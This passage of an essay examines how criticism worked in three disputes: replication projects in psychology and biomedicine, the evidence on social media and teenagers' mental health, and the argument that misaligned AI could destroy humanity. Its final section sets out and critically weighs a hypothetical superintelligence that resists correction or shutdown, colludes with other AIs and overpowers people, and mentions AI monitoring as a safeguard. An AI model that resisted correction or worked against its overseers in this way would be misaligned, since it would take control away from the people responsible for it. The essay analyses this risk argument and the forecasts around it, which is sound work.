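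Researchers still disagree about how to define a successful replication. The SCORE team used 13 definitions, which gave replication rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulations to show that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a finding replicated, much as Gilbert's team had argued. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. The SCORE team agrees that the ideal rate is unknown and says the real problem is overconfidence in single studies, which is a milder warning than the one in Ioannidis's title.

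The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which first released its results in 2025, tested biomedical experiments on rodents and cells. *Reproducibility*, an article in *eLife*, explains that the initiative assessed the research of one country, while earlier projects had covered particular fields. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications. A committee that had not seen the results rejected 53, for reasons such as departures from the plan or samples that were too small. That left valid tests of 45 experiments, of which between 20% and 44% succeeded, depending on the definition of success.

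These rates may be too pessimistic. Measurements varied more than in the original experiments, so many replications had less statistical power than the team had planned. The team also found mistakes in its data after releasing the first version, and corrected 26 replications. Even so, the effect was smaller than the original in 41 of the 45 experiments.

Critics have been just as strict with claims that research does replicate. In November 2023 a team that included Nosek reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of replications of 16 new findings had succeeded, and credited practices such as large samples and preregistration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked the project's public records and found that the team had not preregistered its main analysis, although the paper said it had. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, less than a year after publication, which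 is quick for a retraction over a mistake. The team called the false statement an honest mistake and disagreed with some of the other criticisms.

### Why rigorous criticism came easily

Cost was probably the main reason. Ranehill's team needed 200 people for one session each, while a definitive trial of dietary fat would have had to follow tens of thousands for years. So we know most about research that is cheap to repeat. The Brazilian project excluded experiments costing more than about $1,300 per replication, and SCORE completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers.

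Shared data also helped. Gilbert's team, Etz and Vandekerckhove, and Bak-Coleman and Devezer all worked from files that the researchers they criticised had made public. But sharing is still incomplete. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58% from the final data, but only 28% from the raw data.

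Critics and proponents also belonged to the same profession. They published in the same journals, could judge each other's methods, and sometimes reviewed each other's work. Carney recommended publishing Ranehill's paper even though it contradicted her own. No industry stood to lose much if ego depletion turned out to be false. Researchers had reputations to protect, but they could also build them by finding mistakes.

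The general warning seems to have led to more testing than the fame of any single finding, because it gave funders a reason to pay for replications of obscure work. According to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer replication grants about ten years ago. FORRT's public database, *Has this study been replicated?*, now lists more than 4,700 findings that someone has tried to replicate or reproduce. But researchers often still cite papers that failed to replicate, so their use of the results has not improved as much as the testing has.

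### Political use

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which cited a "reproducibility crisis" among its reasons. It directed federal agencies to rely on transparent, reproducible research, as reformers had long urged. But it also put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. Many scientists, including some reformers, feared that officials would use the order to discard findings they disliked.

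The replication projects give little support for using the order that way. They mostly tested single results from single papers, while a regulation usually relies on many studies that use different methods. A success rate of about half is a good reason to check a finding before acting on it, but an official cannot tell from the rate which findings are false.

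## Social media and teenagers' mental health

Researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to grow up without social media, so they study whether it harms them through surveys, short experiments and historical comparisons, all of which leave room for disagreement. Ego depletion was easier to test because psychologists could repeat one experiment in dozens of laboratories. The warning that social media harms teenagers reached a mass audience twice, through a magazine article in 2017 and a bestselling book in 2024. Eight months after the book came out, Australia passed a law to keep children under 16 off the main platforms.

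### Harm to a person and harm to a generation

The warning combines two claims. One is that ordinary use substantially raises a teenager's risk of depression, anxiety or other harm. The other is that the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries. Jonathan Haidt, the New York University social psychologist who wrote the 2024 book, and his colleague Zach Rausch treat the two claims separately in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026).

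Social media could make some teenagers mentally ill even if other causes account for most of the national rise in teenage mental illness. It could also harm a generation in ways that comparisons between individuals miss, because teenagers without accounts are also harmed if their friends stop meeting in person.

People often confuse the claim that social media harms the mental health of whole populations of teenagers with the claim that it harms some individuals. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the US Senate that a National Academies report did not support the first claim. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

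Most of the scientific dispute is about depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of teenagers experience direct harms online, such as bullying and sexual harassment. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

### Twenge's article and thousands of regressions

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. She blamed phones for much of the recent decline in teenagers' mental health. Part of her evidence came from national surveys in which teenagers who spent more time on screens were less happy.

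Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University responded to this research in January 2019. They analysed three large American and British surveys, two of which Twenge had used, covering 355,358 adolescents in total. They worried that researchers could get almost any answer from such data by choosing which questions measured well-being, which measured technology use, and which other factors, such as family income, to adjust for.

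They used specification curve analysis, in which researchers run a separate regression for every defensible combination of those choices and look at the whole range of results instead of picking one. The three surveys allowed 372, 40,966, and more than 600 million combinations, so they ran a sample of about 20,000 for the third. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being.

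Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in 2022 with a reanalysis of the same data. They objected that one survey's measures of well-being included whether a child was obedient or shared toys, and that if researchers run every combination of questions, the irrelevant ones can outweigh the few about depression. When the team looked only at social media and symptoms such as depression and anxiety, the typical standardised association was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys. For girls that is roughly 4% of the variation, ten times the original figure.

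Social media use can explain a small share of the variation in mental health and still be associated with a large difference between the heaviest and lightest users. Haidt and Rausch calculate from the British survey that 14-year-old girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who used it for less than one hour. None of these figures shows whether heavy use causes depression, because unhappy girls may spend more time online.

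In a 2019 study, a Canadian team led by Taylor Heffer followed students over time to test whether social media use led to depressive symptoms or the other way round. Social media use did not predict later depressive symptoms, but among adolescent girls, depressive symptoms predicted more social media use. The team called its paper a reply to an article Twenge had published in a psychology journal. Specialists therefore had a claim to answer even without *The Atlantic*, though the magazine probably made an answer seem more urgent.

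### *The Anxious Generation* and its first critics

In *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, Haidt argued that a childhood spent on phones had replaced one spent playing with other children, and he recommended no social media before 16. Within days, the psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature*. She wrote that researchers had searched for large effects and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. She attributed the associations that studies did find over time to young people with existing problems using social media more, or differently.

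Anyone could check the studies Odgers cited, and Haidt and Rausch did. They object that one of her three sources measured emailing and messaging instead of time on social media, and that another mixed social media with other screen use and found no sign of an effect in either direction. Both objections are good, but their objection to the third source, Heffer's paper, is weaker. They say it also found some evidence that social media use leads to depression, whereas Heffer's team had concluded the opposite.

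Newer studies do give Haidt more support. In a large American study of children, increases in social media use predicted later depression. Another team using the same data found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. But Haidt and Rausch acknowledge in a note that a study published as they finished their chapter found no effect of social media use on later symptoms in either sex.

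Other critics attacked the quality of the research. Reason's *The Bad Science Behind Jonathan Haidt's Call to Regulate Social Media* counted 476 studies in the book and complained that two-thirds predated 2010. It said only 22 had data on either heavy social media use or serious mental problems among adolescents, and none had data on both. The last count depends on what "serious" means, since the book includes a graph from the British survey showing depression by hours of use.

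### The dispute over 27 experiments

Experiments can show cause more directly. In most of them, researchers ask some participants to use less social media for a while and then compare their moods with those of the other participants. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in a meta-analysis published in early 2024. He must have done most of the work before Haidt's book came out, so the book cannot have prompted it.

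Ferguson found an average effect of d = 0.088, about 9% of a standard deviation, in favour of less social media. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.018 to 0.197, which includes zero. He concluded that the experiments undermined causal claims by Haidt and Twenge, and wrote on Twitter that reducing social media time had "NO impact on mental health". The claim on Twitter was wrong even on his own figures, because an interval reaching almost 0.2 does not rule out a benefit.

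David Stein, an independent researcher, published the first detailed reply in April, in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*. Haidt and Rausch hired him that summer and drew on his work in a series on their newsletter, After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024). They argued that Ferguson should have separated short experiments from longer ones, because heavy users might feel worse for the first few days without social media, as smokers do without cigarettes, and better later. In Ferguson's data, the average effect was −0.17 for experiments shorter than a week and 0.20 for experiments of at least two weeks.

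Matthew Jané, a graduate student who specialised in meta-analysis, objected the same day, in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* (2024), that these were simple averages. A meta-analysis normally weights each study by 1/(v + τ²), where v is the study's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, so larger studies have more influence. The largest study here had 1,661 participants and an effect of only 0.09. Haidt and Rausch had also reported no confidence intervals, and had chosen the two-week dividing line after seeing the results.

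Jané then treated the length of each experiment as a continuous variable and found almost no relationship between length and effect. Haidt and Rausch replied that one unusual ten-week experiment had hidden the relationship. Its participants had cut back on three platforms but spent more time on other apps, so their total screen time did not fall.

In a second post, *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, Jané (2024) accepted that a curve would fit better than a straight line. He fitted one with and without the disputed experiment and got nearly identical, very uncertain results. He also showed that the average halved, to 0.098, when he counted only experiments longer than two weeks.

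Jané's published code contains a slip that affects these tests. It places two experiments by Melissa Hunt's team in the group lasting two weeks or more, but elsewhere records each as lasting one week. Stein lists them as lasting three and four weeks. Both showed larger benefits than average, so the slip makes longer experiments look less effective. Counting them as longer experiments would raise Jané's 0.098 to roughly 0.12–0.14, still well below 0.20.

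On 10 September, Haidt and Rausch revised their post. They added weights and confidence intervals, thanked Jané and others, and kept the original text online. The second instalment on After Babel described mistakes in Ferguson's data. The experiment he had scored as the strongest evidence in favour of social media compared 30 minutes of using it with 30 minutes of sitting in a quiet room doing nothing. Participants felt worse after both, but more so after doing nothing. One of the experiment's authors thanked Stein for describing it accurately. Ferguson stood by his interpretation but agreed that he had counted the experiment's 40 participants as 80.

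In After Babel's third instalment, Stein changed that experiment's effect size, and the interval no longer included zero. He then corrected the other mistakes he had identified and removed two experiments that did not fit Ferguson's criteria. The main estimates were then as follows.

| Experiments included | Average benefit (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 27, Ferguson's analysis | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
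| Ten lasting two weeks or more, Haidt and Rausch's revised analysis | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| The same ten, Jané's analysis | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.36 |
| 25, with Stein's corrections | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| 11 that measured depression or anxiety | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |

The two analyses of the same ten experiments differ mostly in their uncertainty. Jané's interval is wider partly because he used a model in which effects vary as much among these ten as in the whole collection.

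### What the two sides agreed on

By October 2024 Ferguson had acknowledged errors in his sample sizes and promised to check his effect sizes. Stein and Jané agreed that his data were a poor basis for any conclusion about depression, because he had averaged it with other outcomes, such as loneliness and self-esteem. Jané thought that social media probably harms mental health on average, but that these experiments were not good evidence of it.

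Researchers still disagreed about withdrawal from social media. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reported that cutting back or quitting worsened mental health in experiments shorter than a week (effect size −0.175) and improved it in longer ones (0.156). Jané (2024), in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, had already criticised a draft for using Ferguson's faulty data and another arbitrary cutoff.

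Jané and two contributors started again from the original experiments in *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*. Their first results showed a small benefit and no good evidence of withdrawal. But their code divided the effects by the groups' average scores instead of the standard deviations their formula called for. They later took the results down, citing concerns about data quality. By then, both sides had made mistakes that people could find only because the data or code was public.

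A larger meta-analysis in 2025 covered 32 experiments with 5,544 participants. According to Haidt and Rausch, it found benefits of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety after excluding problematic studies. Another 2025 meta-analysis found that giving up social media had no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction, though most of its experiments lasted a week or less. The average benefit for depression and anxiety is therefore probably real but small, at least for the mostly college-aged people in these experiments.

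Whether a small effect matters depends partly on the tail of the distribution. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people score that low. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 5.0%, a drop of about a third. The sceptical blogger Mike Males calls effects of this size "trivial".

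The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that everyone benefits equally, that young teenagers respond like students, and that the benefit lasts. Participants also know whether they have given up social media, so those who have read that it causes depression may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. Meta dismissed its own 2020 experiment on these grounds. People who left Facebook for a week had reported less depression and anxiety, but Meta's staff considered the results "tainted" by the "existing media narrative". Meta had an interest in saying so, but publicity could bias such experiments.

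Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and economists found that symptoms of mental illness rose after it arrived. This was before the publicity about social media's harms, so few students could have expected Facebook to make them depressed, and expectation is unlikely to explain the rise. The finding is good evidence of harm, although Facebook in 2005 was very different from TikTok today.

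### Haidt's open review documents

Since 2019 Haidt and Twenge, later joined by Rausch, have collected studies on both sides in a public Google document. Haidt describes it in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* as the first of many "Collaborative Review Docs". The idea was to let other researchers comment and suggest missing studies.

The documents helped critics. Ferguson found some of the experiments he used through two blog posts that took their list from Haidt and Twenge's document. Aaron Brown, who had attacked the studies in that document, praised Haidt for answering critics "without rancor or name-calling". Haidt also encouraged Stein to criticise his posts and later hired him, which few proponents of a famous claim would do.

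But a shared list of studies does not settle how to weigh them. The most useful criticism in 2024 appeared on blogs, after each side had published its conclusions. An adversarial collaboration would have made both sides choose the outcomes, the minimum study length and the smallest effect that would matter before looking at the results, which would probably have saved months of argument. Jané offered to help Haidt plan a new meta-analysis.

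Haidt also co-wrote a survey of experts, listed in his *Academic Articles*, which reported strong agreement that 25 of 26 claims from his book were probably true. This agreement is useful to know about, but it does not test the claims.

The size of Haidt's audience made the exchange rougher. Strangers accused Jané of working for drug companies or social media companies, though he was a student living with his parents to save on rent. His supporters also misrepresented him, in a note attached to one of Haidt's tweets that cited Jané's post as showing that cutting back on social media "has no effect", which he had not said. Jané wrote that he knew nothing about the research on social media and mental health, and that he responded because of the poor statistics in Haidt and Rausch's reanalysis. Haidt's fame may have helped the reanalysis reach Jané, but he does not mention it when explaining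 his motives, so he is a weaker example of publicity attracting a critic than McIntyre was in the hockey stick case.

Przybylski has faced similar scrutiny. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, a commentary in *Clinical Psychological Science*, objects that he and Matti Vuorre combined different groups and technologies, and that Meta was involved in designing one of their studies. Critics can fairly raise Meta's involvement in the design if they can say how it might have changed the result, but merely naming the company would be an attack on motives.

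### Two chapters in one report

The 2026 *World Happiness Report* gave each side a chapter. Haidt and Rausch wrote theirs as a case for the prosecution and urged readers to look at their critics' work. They present seven kinds of evidence, including surveys of teenagers, parents and teachers, leaked company documents, and experiments. They ask readers to decide which answer is more likely, as in a civil trial, because they think it could be catastrophic to wrongly allow children access to social media, whereas wrongly delaying it would do little harm.

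The surveys show how many people believe that social media is harmful. In one, 34% of young American adults wished Instagram had never existed, and 47% said the same of TikTok. Haidt and Rausch compare social media to a food allergy, whose effects people can notice for themselves within minutes. The comparison is reasonable for lost sleep or bullying, but less so for depression, which has many causes. Some respondents may also be repeating what they have heard during years of news coverage.

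Haidt and Rausch are more cautious about the national trends. They say their evidence makes it much more plausible that social media caused the rise in mental illness, but does not prove it. They estimate that social media harms more than ten million American adolescents a year. Even if that is right, we cannot infer from it how many more adolescents are depressed than would have been without social media.

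In the opposing chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) look at how experts used the evidence in reports by the American Psychological Association, the National Academies and the US Surgeon General. The Surgeon General wanted to limit children's access further, while the National Academies warned against going beyond the data. Only four of the 617 journal articles the reports cited appeared in all three.

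This overlap is less surprising given that the Surgeon General's report cited only 64 journal articles, so no more than 64 could have appeared in all three. A more worrying finding is that only 59 of the 355 articles about social media used methods that could plausibly show cause, although an AI system made that judgement from abstracts alone. Some citations were wrong. The psychologists' association, for example, claimed that endless scrolling is especially risky for the young and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that did not examine social media.

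The chapters contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski do not claim that social media is safe. They accept that governments must sometimes act on incomplete evidence, but they want officials to be honest about how uncertain that evidence is. They also warn that age limits could hurt young people who depend on online friendships, a harm that Haidt and Rausch barely take into account.

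### Australia's age limit

The link between Haidt's book and Australia's law is unusually direct. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said he began work on a state ban after his wife read the book and told him to do something. The national government took up the idea. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and organisations signed an open letter calling an age limit too blunt an instrument.

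The government introduced its bill on 21 November, gave the public about a day to comment, and passed it by the end of the month. Weeks earlier, Ferguson had promised to correct his meta-analysis. The peer-reviewed reanalysis by Thrul and colleagues and the larger meta-analysis appeared in 2025. The law therefore passed before specialists had finished assessing the criticism, much as official dietary advice had come before the trials.

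But waiting another year would probably not have changed the vote. The later studies changed the estimated benefit by perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation, and a legislator worried about sexual harassment or blackmail did not need them to decide how to vote. The rushed consultation did more harm to criticism of the policy itself, including questions about whether platforms could check ages reliably and what would happen to isolated teenagers who lost their accounts.

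The limit took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that fail to take reasonable steps. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This early figure is a rough measure of compliance, since one child can have several accounts and open new ones, and it does not measure changes in mental health.

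Unlike the experiments, the law can test what happens when most of a teenager's friends leave social media at the same time. Haidt and Rausch expect the benefits to be larger in that case. In a 2023 study, American students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram on their own, but would have paid to have everyone on campus give them up together.

A fairly small study should be able to detect the effect. Two comparable groups of about 400 teenagers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If evasion halved the effect, each group would need about 1,600. Finding comparable groups is harder, because fifteen-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds in the same school share friends, so the law affects both. Comparing Australian teenagers with those in New Zealand would reduce this problem, but the two countries' schools, economies and health services differ.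 Researchers will also need measures such as hospital admissions for self-harm alongside questionnaires, because Australian teenagers have heard for years that leaving social media will make them happier, which may influence their answers.

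## The claim that misaligned AI could destroy humanity

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers can study what happens to Australian teenagers under the age limit, but nobody can safely test whether a very capable AI would destroy humanity, so critics have to examine the reasoning behind the claim and whatever evidence present systems provide.

### The argument in four steps

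The best-known recent version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, sets out their reasoning, which has roughly four steps:

1. Companies build a superintelligence, an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. Several companies are trying to, AI could speed up the research, and no law of physics rules it out.
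2. Its goals differ from ours. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. Success in training doesn't guarantee the intended goals either. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream.
3. It resists correction. A system that plans well will achieve almost any goal more reliably if nobody switches it off or changes the goal.
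4. It prevails. It could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody expects. Humanity dies as a side effect of whatever the AI is doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" only to describe behaviour. In their sense, a chess program wants to win because it defends its pieces and sets traps.

The conclusion needs all four steps, so a good objection to any one of them weakens it. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be about 41%. A critic could therefore refute the claim that disaster is nearly certain and still leave an enormous risk.

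### The waves of publicity

The argument was made long before it became famous. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, traces its main ideas to mailing lists, white papers and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. It already had a capable critic in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky at length over whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Reviewers of the 2025 book were still arguing about that question.

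The first big wave of publicity came in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The second came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

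The statement gave no reasons, so critics had little to examine except the signatures. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who accepted that some signatories were sincere but thought others were running a con, using the supposed danger to advertise their systems and attract money. This criticism is about motives, and even if it were true of every executive who signed, it would not affect any of the four steps.

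In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus complains instead that the main effect of the warnings has been to make AI companies too powerful. That is a reason to regret the publicity, but the warnings could still be correct.

Two more waves followed in 2025, with a forecast called *AI 2027* in April and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September. In the latest warning, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In September 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) was already asking why this warning had spread so much further than others, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* by denying the first step, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence.

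### How *AI 2027* estimated a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI companies automate their own research and build a superintelligence within about three years. In one ending the superintelligence kills everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Unlike the 2023 statement, the story came with supporting research and code that critics could check.

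The code estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit that gives people and AI systems the same tasks. METR calculates each AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that the AI completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the best model in early 2025 had a horizon of about 15 minutes. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought ten years.

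The forecasters then estimated how quickly the horizon would grow, starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to two main possibilities. Growth could be "exponential", with every doubling taking the same time, or "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the superexponential case, if the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. This total never exceeds 10T, which here is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point and the formula gives meaningless answers for later dates.

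The table shows how long each case would take, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Horizon at the start | Horizon needed | Doublings | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

The full model then shortened these times, on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research, and added some months for making the system fast and cheap. The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated method, which started from the date when AI would match the best humans on a research benchmark and added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps.

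### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecasters' explanation. By titotal's account, publicity prompted the critique. Titotal had been happy to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. McIntyre, also from outside the field, came to the hockey stick graph in a similar way.

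Titotal's main objection was that the forecasters had given almost no reason for choosing this curve. One of the reasons they did give even supported the opposite conclusion. They had argued that faster growth was more likely because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer for release, more time had passed between models than their release dates suggest, so progress had been slower than it looked.

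The last row of the table shows another problem. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can do nothing useful, yet on the superexponential curve it becomes a superhuman coder only 16 months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The curves also fitted the past badly. Running the model backwards implied that AI research had become about 66% faster since 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the speedup from AI at 3 to 30%. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal showed that two curves with three adjustable numbers each could fit them almost equally well, although one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached a horizon of a few months. A graph that the forecasters had shared widely did not come from their model.

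### What the forecasters accepted and rejected

The forecasters paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes, and paid the same to another critic, Peter Johnson. They dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that the graph misrepresented their model.

They also found that a bug had caused much of the poor fit. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of those numbers, about 3.1. The forecasters had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. When run backwards in time, the faulty code produced values below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better, but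 the forecasters admitted that this was luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

They did not accept that the starting horizon exposed a flaw in the curve. They argued that if doublings get easier as AI improves, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the doubling time and the 10% figure, neither of which the data could establish.

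The forecasters eventually decided that they should have given the superexponential case more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. They also argued that planning and correcting mistakes matter more in longer tasks, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. These are reasons to expect growth to speed up eventually, but they do not show when or by how much.

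The forecasters first replied that the critique did not significantly change their estimate, but later edited the reply to say it might. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, fixing the problems that titotal and Johnson found, along with a few others, moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Few critics in earlier disputes got a famous estimate changed so much so quickly.

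The forecasters replaced the model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their personal estimates, which were also based on other evidence. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland saw a 50% chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
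|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the change in July 2025 partly to the corrections. Newspapers then reported the new model as a much bigger retreat than it was. They compared the new median dates with 2027, which the forecasters had called the single most likely year, but the old medians had also been later than 2027. This made an ordinary revision look like an admission that the warning was wrong, as had happened with nuclear winter.

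Uptake of criticism continued for more than a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons. They now preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

### The forecast after the correction

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

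METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

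Titotal had argued that the model could not support a precise date, and the surprise in November supports that view. But it would also have been a mistake to take the model's flaws as evidence that superhuman coders were far away. The new forecast has a weakness too. It relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

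The whole exchange was about when the first step of the argument will happen. Titotal's objections do not bear on whether a superintelligence would have the wrong goals or could defeat humanity.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published no model or code, so reviewers had to look for gaps in their reasoning, and several found the same one. Their book says humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that this makes sense only if AI jumps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book barely defends. If progress is gradual, people can learn from mistakes made with weaker systems. Kraus likewise sees no reason to expect a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop.

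In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument does not depend on a sudden jump, and Yudkowsky has said the same. They have a point, because even gradual progress must at some stage produce the first AI that could win a fight with humanity, and nobody can rehearse that fight. How much we can learn from earlier systems depends on how similar they are to that one. The objection therefore weakens the case for the book's near-certainty more than the case for serious risk. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked what the core argument does depend on, if critics keep naming the wrong things. A list of premises in the book would have prevented much of this dispute.

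In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own could kill everyone. She compares human plans to contain it to five-year-olds trying to outwit their parents. But she doubts that companies would have to give a very intelligent system such goals, since they might just build a much better ChatGPT. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* also says that the book never establishes that capable AI must come to want things.

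Kraus disputes the comparison with evolution, because evolution had no engineer to pause it, run tests and make changes. He also suggests practical obstacles to an AI takeover, such as better security at AI companies and cheap AI systems that monitor more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that advanced systems might instead work together against people.

Transformer's *Book Review* mostly criticizes the book's prose, which it calls "unbearably smug", but it also asks why an AI with different goals would exterminate humans when humans keep monkeys around. One commenter asked which of the book's arguments the reviewer rejected. The commenter also pointed out that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, which weakens the monkey example.

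In *The end is nigh*, published in the Spectator, Ball (2025) calls the book "third-rate sci-fi" and compares its parables to a school play about road safety. Along with the ridicule, he reasonably objects that the book skips over how such an AI would come about and why every safeguard would fail.

| Review | Steps it disputes | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| Collier | 1 (a sudden jump) and 3 (only one attempt) | Argued |
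| Kraus | 2, 3 and 4 | Argued |
| The Argument | 1 and 2, and whether warning signs would come in time for 3 | Argued |
| Changing Lanes | 2 | Argued |
| Transformer | 4 | Mostly about style, with one argued objection |
| Ball | 1, 3 and 4 | Mostly mockery, with one argued objection |

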